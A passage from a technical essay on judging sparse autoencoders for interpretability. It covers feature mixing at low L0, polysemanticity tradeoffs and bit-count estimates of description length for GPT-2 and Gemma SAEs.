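With the model split after the third of its 12 layers, about 150 bits per token were enough to match the uncompressed model's perplexity (a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better). One version used 156 bits, including 33 for the side message, and had a perplexity of 20.64, against 20.71 without compression. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of understanding longer passages, was 27.1 percent, down from 29.6 percent without compression. Later layers took more bits. After the ninth layer, a 433-bit code gave a perplexity of 20.97.

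These figures can't be compared directly with an SAE's description length. De Andrade and colleagues trained the language model from scratch with a penalty on the number of bits, so its activations took fewer bits to send. An SAE has to describe the activations of a model trained without that penalty. Much of the saving came from changing the model. When they ran Zstandard, a general-purpose compression program, it reduced an ordinary GPT-2's activations only to 96 percent of their original size, but reduced the specially trained model's activations to 18 percent.

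Still, low description length alone doesn't produce interpretable parts. The receiver of this very short message gets 768 rounded neuron values, which are as hard to interpret as those in any other dense activation. The side message is no easier to interpret, because its numbers have meaning only within the network that uses them.

Ayonrinde and colleagues can answer that they propose minimising bits only among codes that satisfy independent additivity, which this one doesn't. The answer is fair, but it means that the restriction is largely responsible for making a code readable, and the bit count is used only to choose among codes that are already supposed to be readable.

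The restriction may not be enough either. A linear decoder still allows a latent that always mixes two unrelated concepts, because that latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that an SAE of limited width has an incentive to merge concepts that often occur together, and that the degree of mixing should therefore be measured separately. They use L0 as the rate, so their result isn't directly about bits. But counting bits would not obviously remove the incentive, since sending one latent for two concepts that nearly always appear together takes fewer bits than sending two.

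### A short description of what?

Some researchers doubt whether an SAE gives a short description of a network at all. An SAE with 25,000 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small has about 38 million weights, while the layer has about 7 million. Someone who only wanted a compact description of the network could keep the original weights or train a smaller model.

Defenders of the description-length view reply that the description should be of the network's behaviour on its data. If a network packs many features into few dimensions, what it computes depends on which features are present, so a description has to cover many inputs. Describing every input from scratch would take an enormous amount of space. An SAE could shorten the description by supplying recurring parts, so that each new input is a new combination of them. Training a smaller model with the same abilities wouldn't help, because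 it would have about as much behaviour to describe.

This reply is plausible, but it depends heavily on which parts a description may use and how it may combine them. If any computer program counts, some program would very likely give a shorter description than the SAE. If descriptions must be circuits of additions and multiplications, measured by their number of connections, it isn't clear that an SAE improves even on the original network. The defenders don't have a formal argument for their choice of allowed descriptions. One candidate measure is the length of a formal proof about what the network does. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite work by Chan and others, who found that a better understanding of a model led to shorter proofs about its performance.

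The proposal counts only the bits needed to describe activations at one place in the network, not the computation that produced them. Even for those activations, the count doesn't provide an explanation that a person could use. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that someone still has to work out what each latent means and put it into words. Two SAEs could need the same number of bits even if each latent takes a few words to describe in one and a paragraph in the other.

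### A later test on a vision model

Pearce and Sharkey later took part in a larger study that used description length to question whether a single direction should be the basic unit of an SAE. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) suspect that many concepts occupy a small region with several dimensions, which a single direction can't capture. Their method groups the decoder's directions into blocks and selects whole blocks, and all the values within an active block can vary freely. The 2024 proposal had already mentioned such grouped dictionaries as an interesting case.

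Identifying directions as a block can save bits without changing L0. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 directions in 4,096 blocks of four. Identifying one active block takes 12 bits, while identifying its four directions separately would take 56. L0 is four in both cases, so a frontier plot would not show the saving.

Fel and colleagues trained three versions of their method on DINOv3, a vision model, and all three described its activations more compactly than dictionaries of single directions did. The recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. They used description length to choose the block size, because choosing by reconstruction alone would have favoured larger blocks.

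Fel and colleagues also ran a synthetic test. Each data point was a sum of points from a few known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Single blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of the shapes they matched, compared with about 53 percent for single latents of a TopK SAE. Some advantage was to be expected, because the data followed the assumptions behind the block design. The results on trained networks are less tidy but don't depend on synthetic data. In InceptionV1, an older image model, earlier researchers had found a set of neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. Using blocks, Fel and colleagues found that these neurons all read from one continuous set of curves.

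## The case that the best score can go to the wrong dictionary

The frontier plot and the bit count both favor dictionaries that reconstruct accurately from a sparse or short code, but neither compares the dictionary with the features the network actually uses. Researchers can make that comparison on synthetic data, where they choose the features themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025; ICML 2026). They found that when L0 is lower than the number of active features, a dictionary that mixes features can reconstruct better than the correct one, in which case a researcher who relied on the frontier would reject the correct dictionary.

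### Fifty known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, all at right angles to each other. The most common feature is active in 34.5 percent of samples and the rarest in 5 percent. Random correlations make some pairs appear together more often than chance and others less often. On average, 11 features are active at once, an average they call the true L0. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one for each feature, and set L0 to 5, 11 or 18.

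With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the true features. With an L0 of 18, it mixed features in some latents but still got many right. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were especially bad.

They then built an SAE by hand, with the true directions in both its encoder and decoder, and let it use only five latents per sample on average. On 100,000 samples, this correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with the same L0 had an error of 2.73. The trained SAE reconstructed better whenever L0 was below 11. This held even at an L0 of 1, where its latents bore little resemblance to the true features.

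In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution, and training moved it away. The data had five features, each active in 40 percent of samples, so the true L0 was 2, but they set the SAE's L0 to 1.8. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each took on some of it. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely appear together.

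An SAE that starts training with too low an L0 can keep wrong features even after its L0 rises. In the 50-feature model, an SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 still learned the correct ones.

### Why mixing lowers the error

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had already described the same behaviour in SAEs with too few latents. The paper calls it hedging because, when a latent can't represent two features separately, it represents one of them plus a bit of the other.

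Suppose a dictionary has one latent and the data has two features, both of strength 1 and at right angles to each other. Feature 1 is present in a quarter of samples. Feature 2 is present in a fifth of those samples and no others. If the latent stands for feature 1 alone, the reconstruction leaves out feature 2 in the 5 percent of samples that contain it, so the average squared error is 0.05.

If the latent also writes 0.2 of feature 2, the missing amount when both features are present falls from 1 to 0.8, and the squared error from 1 to 0.64. When only feature 1 is present, the extra 0.2 is wrong, but its square is only 0.04. The average squared error is now 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.04, a fifth lower than before. Squared error penalises one large miss more than several small ones, so accepting a small error whenever feature 1 appears alone can lower the average.

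When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on this case, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

An SAE with a low L0 may have a latent for every feature, but it can't activate all the latents an input requires at once. If feature 2's latent has to stay off, the latent for feature 1 can reduce the error by also reconstructing part of feature 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this for SAEs that have no biases and use the same directions to encode and decode.

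The first theorem covers two features at right angles and two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. If the features sometimes appear together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. In the paper's numerical example, feature 1 appears alone in 40 percent of samples, both features appear in another 40 percent, and neither appears in the rest. The correct dictionary reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it is alone but misses feature 2 whenever both appear, for an expected error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards feature 2, with weights of 0.6 on feature 1 and 0.4 on feature 2, reduces the expected error to about 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for feature 1 and another for the sum of both features reduces it to zero.

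The second theorem covers any number of features. It requires only that, in some samples, latent i fires while feature j is present but its latent has to stay off. Call these samples A, let m_i and m_j be the strengths of the two features, and tilt latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε. The expected error then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{error}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;E[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

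In samples A, the tilt reduces the error in proportion to ε. In every other sample where latent i fires, it adds an error proportional to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the total error, so the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum. This holds whenever any sample has more active features than the SAE may use.

The theorems don't fully match the experiments. They require only that features sometimes appear together, which independent features also do, but in the five-feature experiment the mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero. The equation also implies a positive tilt in every case, but negatively correlated features produced negative mixing.

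The biases that the theorems leave out probably explain the difference. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on two independent features, the latent learned feature 1 cleanly and the decoder bias learned feature 2 with a strength of 0.2, the share of samples in which feature 2 was present. Because the bias supplies this average, the latent only needs to correct it. The best correction is the rate at which feature 2 appears when feature 1 is present minus the rate when feature 1 is absent. This is zero for independent features, positive for positively correlated ones and negative for negatively correlated ones.

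### Polysemanticity as a third axis

Mencattini and colleagues propose adding a third axis to the usual plot to measure how mixed the latents are. On synthetic data, they define the polysemanticity of a dictionary with D latents as

$$P = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(w_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

where w_i is the direction of latent i and v_ℓ is the direction of true concept ℓ. A latent that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to the sum. An equal mixture of two concepts at right angles adds 1/2.

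They then consider the lowest rate an SAE can have when its error and its polysemanticity must both stay below chosen limits. By their monotonicity theorem, tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never lower this minimum rate. A stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of the larger set that contains it. The same argument applies to the lowest error at a given rate.

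The proof doesn't use any property of L0, the paper's measure of the rate, so the theorem still holds if the rate is a number of bits. The theorem is also weak, because it allows the penalty for purity to be zero.

To find out how large the cost is, they make stronger assumptions. Concepts lie at right angles and always have strength 1, the SAE has no biases, and each latent writes a sum of whole concepts. A monosemantic SAE then has two options for each active concept. It can turn on the latent, which adds 1 to L0, or leave the concept out, which adds 1 to the squared error. With D now standing for the average error and R for the rate, this gives

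$$D + R = \text{expected number of active concepts}$$

They call the resulting cost the "rate tax". Suppose three concepts are active on average, and a polysemantic SAE has an error of 0.5 with an L0 of 2. A monosemantic SAE needs an L0 of at least 2.5 to match that error, so the tax is at least 0.5. The tax can be higher because a monosemantic SAE with too few latents has to leave out whole concepts, which makes only certain error values possible. If the closest possible error below 0.5 is 0.4, the SAE needs an L0 of 2.6.

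This calculation doesn't carry over to bits, because a rare latent takes more bits each time it fires than a common one. Encoding whether a concept is present takes about 0.47 bits per token if it appears on 10 percent of tokens, and 0.08 if it appears on 1 percent. Leaving the concept out adds 0.10 to the squared error in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Removing one unit of error therefore takes 4.7 bits with the common concept and about 8 with the rare one, so error and bits no longer add up to a fixed total. There may still be a tax in bits, but it would need a separate derivation.

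Mencattini and colleagues also disagree with the view that correlation drives mixing. They work through an example with three concepts and two latents, both of which may fire. When the best monosemantic SAE keeps concepts j and k, replacing the latent for j with a joint latent for i and j lowers the error if

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

where each p is the probability that exactly those concepts are active. The condition says that j appears with i more often than without it. If all three concepts appear independently on 60 percent of samples, this holds with no correlation at all. If i accompanies j 40 percent of the time but is otherwise rare, the two are strongly correlated and the condition fails.

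For sparse concepts, though, the disagreement matters less than it seems. If i and j are uncorrelated, i must be active in more than half of all samples for j to appear mostly with i. Few concepts in a language model are that common, so when j does appear mostly with i, the two will usually be correlated. These calculations also leave out biases, which seem to be the reason correlation matters in trained SAEs.

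One test of the tradeoff used TopK SAEs trained on 20 concepts in six dimensions, with a penalty for mixing that used the known concepts. Twenty directions can't all be at right angles in six dimensions, so this test relaxed one of the main assumptions. Stronger limits on polysemanticity still produced worse sparsity-reconstruction frontiers. On average only about 0.6 concepts were active per sample, while the SAEs could use between one and eight latents. Limiting mixing therefore worsened the frontier even when the SAEs usually had enough latents available, which suggests that raising L0 won't always remove the tradeoff.

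### Two explanations with the same score

An activation can also have two explanations under the same dictionary. With the three directions used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the first two latents reconstruct the activation (3.6, 0.8) exactly, with strengths 3.6 and 0.8. The first and third also do, with strengths 3 and 1. Both codes have an L0 of 2 and no error. If the second and third latents stand for different concepts, the two codes explain the same activation differently, and the frontier plot gives no basis for choosing between them.

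An SAE's encoder always returns the same code for the same activation, so users may never notice the problem. But another encoder trained for the same dictionary might return the other code, and neither score would show which code is correct.

Ties like this are possible when directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem by Donoho and Elad that guarantees a sparse code is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries, where μ is the largest cosine similarity between two directions. In the example μ is 0.8, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent. Even with a μ of 0.15, it would cover codes with at most three. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many larger codes are unique in practice. But SAEs only need to reconstruct approximately, which makes near-ties easier to find.

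One of the Gemma Scope SAEs, for layer 16 of a Gemma 2 model, has three latents that nearly satisfy such a relation. According to automatically written labels, one code describes the activation entirely in terms of symbols, while the other also includes expressions of inability. This isn't very strong evidence, because two of the directions are almost copies of each other, and the difference in labels may come more from the labelling method than from the dictionary.

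Counting bits can usually break such a tie, because strengths that a latent often takes need fewer bits than unusual ones, and common latents need fewer bits than rare ones. L0 is a whole number for each activation, so it is too coarse to reflect these differences. However, the shorter of the two codes isn't necessarily the one that matches what the network does.

### Evidence from language models

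The comparison between 4.88 and 2.73 requires the correct dictionary, so nobody can repeat it on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing that can be measured without that dictionary. Decoder directions become more alike when many latents contain some of the same feature, so the researchers averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

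They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens each. They also tested how well small sets of latents predicted labelled concepts in more than 100 tasks. On both models, decoder similarity rose sharply when L0 was very low, and the elbow where the rise began was at an L0 of about 200. The latents also predicted the concepts best near that L0.

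This would mean that L0 is too low in most published SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is between 200 and 250, but most of the open SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. The Neuronpedia SAE described earlier, which is for the same layer, also has an L0 below 100.

They admit that the measure is better at ruling out very low values of L0 than at finding the best one. At layer 5 of Gemma, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range that includes its lowest point, which is away from the elbow. At layer 12, the minimum is at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK but closer to 250 or 300 for JumpReLU. The match with the prediction tasks is also weaker at high L0. They tested only a few layers, and their attempt to find the best L0 automatically during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

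The prediction tasks also can't show that each latent matches one concept. At layer 12, the tests used 16 latents together, and 16 mixed latents may predict a concept well even if none of them represents it cleanly. The results are good evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for these models, but weaker evidence that 200 is correct.

There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a related result on synthetic data, where the L0 that gave the most accurate decoder directions differed from the L0 at which latents fired most accurately.

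*Feature Hedging* measured mixing due to a shortage of latents more directly. Chanin and colleagues took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new ones represented, they should lose those parts, and their directions should shift along the new latents' directions. To allow for chance, they subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. Very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but width mattered much more.

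Narrower dictionaries have less absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, but more hedging, so choosing a width means trading one problem against the other. Matryoshka SAEs do well on absorption, but the small nested parts of their dictionaries have the same hedging problem as any narrow SAE.

Mencattini and colleagues tried to find out whether existing scores track polysemanticity in real SAEs. They took the published scores of TopK and ReLU SAEs from SAEBench and looked at pairs in which one SAE had both a lower L0 and a lower error. Their theory, they argue, predicts that this SAE should look more polysemantic. They counted how often each score put the pair in the opposite order, where 50 percent would be chance:

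| Score | Wrong order, TopK | Wrong order, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| TPP | 53% | 86% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that none of the widely used scores clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated interpretability, the most resource-intensive one, is the worst. But their theorem doesn't imply the ordering they test, because it concerns the least polysemantic SAE that exists within each limit, not any two trained SAEs. An SAE can have lower L0, lower error and purer latents than another simply because its training went better.

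Width may also affect the result. Among SAEs of the same width, a lower L0 usually comes with a higher error, so many of the pairs may compare a wide SAE with a narrow one. Wide SAEs hedge less, so they could well have both purer latents and lower error. If so, the high interpretability scores that count as wrong in this test might be right. Mencattini and colleagues describe the audit as evidence of misalignment in current evaluations, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

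### Whether the toy models are too simple

One defense of the frontier is that the correct dictionary loses only when L0 is too low. In the 50-feature model, it reconstructs almost perfectly once it can use about 11 latents, so a mixture can't beat it by much. Researchers could therefore keep the plot and compare SAEs at higher L0.

That would help if the right L0 were known and the dictionary were wide enough, but neither is likely for a language model. If the elbow at 200 is correct, the whole range of L0 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend is at or below the point where mixing features starts to improve reconstruction. A dictionary that is too narrow can mix features even at the right L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50 features, the best results came at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common, but the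 latents still contained some of the features that had no latent of their own.

Another objection is that real features overlap and are more numerous. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the 50-feature experiment in 40 dimensions, where the features have to overlap, and decoder similarity was still lowest at roughly the true L0. Their much larger *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 overlapping features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. It includes correlations between features and hierarchies in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can appear only when "dog" does. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

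The best reconstruction came from Matching Pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly pick the latent that best matches what remains of the activation and subtract its contribution. These SAEs were poor at recovering the true features, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best but reconstructed poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better but recovered the features less well. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations.

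No SAE came close to perfect recovery. The latents of the best SAEs detected the true features with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the information was in the activations. This is strong evidence that the gap between reconstruction and recovery doesn't depend on using a tiny model with orthogonal features. However, there were four times as many features as latents, so no dictionary could have been completely correct. The test also doesn't place a hand-built dictionary on the frontier, so it can't show how badly the best possible dictionary would score.

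*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, and gave each SAE a latent for every feature and the true L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained between 67 and 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two kinds of data. An SAE with the right width and L0 can therefore still fail to recover the features, at least when they are packed this tightly.

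All these tests assume that each feature is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) replaced the directions with 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs at different values of L0. The SAEs captured the space occupied by each shape best at intermediate sparsity. So the choice of L0 still matters without the single-direction assumption, although a correct dictionary is harder to define when each concept needs several latents.

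The toy models refute the claim that lower error at the same L0 always means a better dictionary, but they can't show how often the claim fails in real language models. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap and correlate, and real models may have properties that nobody has thought to include in synthetic data.

### Whether counting bits would choose correctly

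Neither *Sparse but Wrong* nor the paper by Mencattini and colleagues tests whether description length would pick the correct dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say only that description length can't be used to choose L0 at a fixed width, because the method requires SAEs with nearly equal errors.

In the 50-feature model, which dictionary scores best would depend on the error tolerance. If the tolerance were close to zero, the correct SAE, with an L0 of 11, would pass and the mixed SAE, with an L0 of 5, would be excluded. If the tolerance were 3, the mixed SAE would pass with an error of 2.73. The correct SAE would have to use more than five latents to pass, and it would probably need more bits than the mixed one.

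The two-feature example from the first theorem allows an exact comparison at equal error. The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature, while the mixed dictionary has one for feature 1 alone and one for both features together. Each reconstructs perfectly if it can use as many latents as it needs. The correct dictionary then has an L0 of 1.2 and the mixed one has an L0 of 0.8, so the mixed one scores better on L0. Every strength is 1, so bits are needed only to record which latents are on. Encoding each latent separately takes 1.69 bits per sample with the correct dictionary and 1.94 with the mixed one, so the correct dictionary scores better on description length.

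But this happens only because feature 1 is present in 80 percent of samples, and a latent that is nearly always on takes few bits to encode. Suppose the same two situations each occur in 4 percent of samples instead of 40. The correct dictionary then takes about 0.64 bits per sample and the mixed one about 0.48, so the bit count also favors the mixture. Most latents in a language model's SAE fire on far fewer than half of all tokens, so the second result is more typical.

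## How far L0 departs from a count of bits

L0 counts active latents, while a bit count adds up the bits needed to encode each one. The number of bits per latent depends mostly on the width of the dictionary and varies much less than L0 does. The two measures therefore usually rank SAEs in the same order, and they are most likely to disagree when SAEs have similar L0 but very different widths.

### A bound and the GPT-2 case

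The simplest way to send a sparse code is to list the active latents. Each takes log₂ D bits for its index and B bits for its strength, so the description length is at most

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this bound to an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 latents. They assume strengths are rounded to 8 bits and drop the sign bit because strengths are never negative, so B is 7. Each active latent also needs log₂ 25,000, or about 14.6, bits for its index, which brings its total to about 21.6 bits. A token therefore takes 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits, of which about 950 are for indices and 455 for strengths.

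They compare this with two extremes. One is sending the raw activation, which takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits (or 6,144 with a sign bit, since raw activations can be negative). The other, the sparse extreme, is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. L0 is then 1, and with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens the index takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this second extreme, which is 7 times 1,999. But the bound adds the 7 bits for the strength to the 1,999 for the index instead of multiplying them, so the figure should be 2,006. The SAE still needs fewer bits, but by 30 percent instead of 90. They also point out that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93 percent of the variance while the two extremes lose nothing.

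### Order and frequency

The bound is loose, and Ayonrinde and colleagues don't tighten it for GPT-2. The refinements below start from their figures, but the arithmetic isn't theirs.

The sender could list the 65 indices in any order, and the receiver would rebuild the same activation. There are 65! possible orders, so the list spends log₂(65!), about 302 bits, on an order that nobody needs. The sender can instead number all possible sets of 65 latents and transmit the number of the right set:

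$$\log_2 \binom{25{,}000}{65} \approx 647 \text{ bits}$$

The strengths can follow in index order, so the receiver can still match each one to its latent. The total falls from 1,405 bits to about 1,102, and each index now takes about 10 bits.

Unequal firing frequencies shorten the description further. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule that a message with probability p gets a code of log₂(1/p) bits, so common messages get short codes. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, "on" takes about 10 bits and "off" takes about 0.0014. If it fires on 3 percent of tokens, "on" takes only about 5 bits.

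Suppose 1,000 of the 25,000 latents each fire on 3 percent of tokens, which makes 30 active latents on average, and the other 24,000 share the remaining 35 equally. Encoding every latent separately then takes about 575 bits per token for the indices. With equal frequencies it would take 652. (That is slightly more than 647 because the separate code also lets the number of active latents vary.)

| How the sender identifies the active latents | Index bits | Total with strengths |
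|---|---|---|
| Ordered list of 65 | 950 | 1,405 |
| Unordered set of 65 | 647 | 1,102 |
| Each latent separately, equal frequencies | 652 | 1,107 |
| Each latent separately, unequal frequencies as above | 575 | 1,030 |

For a given width and L0, the description needs the most bits when all features fire equally often. *BitSparse* (2026), which compresses the activations of ordinary ReLU layers, proves a similar result. Its bound also has two parts, the bits needed to identify which values are non-zero and the bits needed to specify those values. Unequal distributions or correlations between positions can only lower the true entropy.

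The saving can be very large. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, trained an SAE on the vectors that two models exchange in place of written messages. Only 50 of its 4,096 latents ever fired. Their format uses 16 bits for each index, or 256 bits for the 16 active latents in each vector, although 12 bits per index are enough to number 4,096 latents. Specifying which 16 of the 50 live latents are active takes only about 42 bits. Wu and Zhu warn that so few live latents may reflect a failure of training, so this SAE is probably not typical. But it shows that width can be a poor guide to how many bits the indices need when many latents are dead.

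### When the lower L0 takes more bits

Two hypothetical SAEs have the same error and a B of 7. The narrow one has 2¹⁴ latents (16,384) and an L0 of 50, and the wide one has 2²⁰ latents (about a million) and an L0 of 45. The bound gives 50 × (7 + 14) = 1,050 bits per token for the narrow SAE and 45 × (7 + 20) = 1,215 for the wide one, so the wide SAE has the longer code despite its better L0.

The reversal remains if we exclude the bits that encode order. The totals become about 836 and 1,029 bits, and the gap widens slightly. Unequal frequencies could undo the reversal if the wide SAE concentrated its activity in a small part of its dictionary much more than the narrow one did.

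Going from 2¹⁴ to 2²⁰ latents raises the number of bits per active latent from 21 to 27. To use no more bits than the narrow SAE, the wide one would need an L0 at least 22 percent lower, which here means 38 or less. (Without the bits that encode the order of the latents, it would need about 36.) Released SAEs span this range of widths. Wider dictionaries usually reach the same error with fewer active latents, so whether counting bits reverses the ranking by L0 depends on how fast L0 falls as the dictionary grows. That has to be measured for each model and type of SAE.

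Width affects the number of bits much less than L0 does, though. With a B of 7, an active latent takes 19 bits at a width of 2¹² latents and 27 at 2²⁰, an increase of 42 percent. The L0 values that Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing range from 20 to 200, a factor of ten. An SAE with an L0 of 40 will take fewer bits than one with an L0 of 100 at any width in common use, unless the precision of their strengths differs greatly.

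### Strengths and counts that vary

The bound includes B bits for every strength, and the right B is rarely known. If 5 bits were enough for GPT-2, as they were for MNIST, the bound would fall from 1,405 to about 1,275. Precision can also reverse the ranking of two SAEs of the same width by L0. At 2¹⁴ latents, an L0 of 50 with 7-bit strengths takes 1,050 bits, but an L0 of 48 with 8-bit strengths takes 1,056.

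Instead of using a single B for the whole dictionary, Fel and colleagues estimate the cost of strengths from how much each one varies. Their formula covers blocks of directions, and for ordinary latents it reduces to

$$\text{value cost} = \sum_i p_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\delta}$$

Here p_i is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, σ_i² is the variance of its strength when it fires, and δ is the squared error allowed in each number. Negative terms count as zero. If a latent always fires at nearly the same strength, the receiver can assume the average, and the sender needs no bits for the value. Once the standard deviation exceeds the allowed error, each doubling adds one bit every time the latent fires. Two SAEs with an L0 of 65 could therefore need quite different numbers of bits to send their values.

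Variation in the number of active latents between tokens has little effect on the total. If the GPT-2 SAE used 35 latents on half of all tokens and 95 on the other half, instead of always using 65, the indices would take about 637 bits on average, plus one bit to indicate which count applies. With a fixed count, they take 647. The values would still take 455 bits on average, so the total would change by less than 1 percent.

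### The cost of the dictionary

A complete description also includes the decoder's D × d numbers. Mencattini and colleagues leave them out because their sender and receiver agree on the SAE in advance.

Whether that matters depends on the dictionary's width and the amount of text. At 8 bits per number, a decoder for GPT-2 small with 2¹⁴ latents adds only about 0.1 bits per token over a billion tokens. One with 2²⁰ latents adds about 6.4 bits per token, which is still less than 1% of a code of about 1,000 bits. Over 10 million tokens, the two decoders add about 10 and 644 bits per token. The wider one then lengthens the code by more than half, so someone who wanted a short description of a small collection of texts could not ignore it.

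Fel and colleagues include the decoder and count ½ log₂ N bits for each of its free parameters, where N is the number of tokens. With more tokens, each parameter can be estimated more precisely, so it takes more bits to record. At a billion tokens, this is about 15 bits per parameter, and the two decoders add about 0.2 and 12 bits per token.

Leaving out the dictionary causes more trouble at the sparse extreme, where every possible text has its own latent. The earlier figure of 2,006 bits assumed that all texts are equally likely. If the sender knows each text's probability, identifying the right latent takes no more bits than identifying the text the model has read so far. A language model with a perplexity of about 21, which de Andrade and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small, can encode text at about 4.4 bits per token. The average position in a 128-token text comes after about 64 tokens,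 so the index would take roughly 300 bits, far fewer than the ordinary SAE needs even after all the refinements above.

So a frequency-aware count of the code alone would favor this dictionary. Its size rules it out, since it would need more entries than anyone could store. Ayonrinde and colleagues expect description length to exclude such trivial solutions, but it does so only when the count includes the decoder.

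Some work on dictionary learning charges for entries during training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) minimises

$$\lVert X - DR\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert R\rVert_1 + \sum_k \lVert r_k\rVert_\infty$$

where X is the data, D is the dictionary matrix and R holds the coefficients. The last term adds up each entry's largest coefficient over the whole dataset, so an entry incurs a charge as soon as any sample uses it. The paper interprets the three terms as code lengths for the error, the coefficients and the dictionary entries. They aren't literal bit counts, because a penalty proportional to a coefficient's size grows much faster than the number of digits needed to write it.

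*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) used an L∞ penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The coding concentrated on fewer dictionary entries than with an L1 penalty, which the paper takes as evidence of a shorter description. That inference is reasonable for the bits needed to describe the dictionary, and probably for those needed for the indices, but the number of entries in use does not show how precise the coefficients have to be. Mendoza Smith's *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* proposes more parameter-efficient dictionaries, which would reduce the bits needed to describe the decoder even if L0 stayed the same.

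### Splitting two features into three latents

Minimizing L0 and minimizing bits can also lead to different choices about what a latent should stand for. As a dictionary grows, narrower latents often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. Some of these distinctions are informative, but they have also found dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small example to examine when splitting shortens a description.

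Take two features, A and B, that are each either present at a fixed strength or absent. A plain dictionary has one latent for A and one for B, and both fire when both features are present. A split dictionary has three latents, one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for A and B together. The third latent's direction is the sum of the other two, and only one latent ever fires at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Their costs are:

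$$\begin{aligned}
\text{plain:}\quad & L_0 = p_A + p_B, && \text{bits} = H(p_A) + H(p_B)\\
\text{split:}\quad & L_0 = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}, && \text{bits} = H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})
\end{aligned}$$

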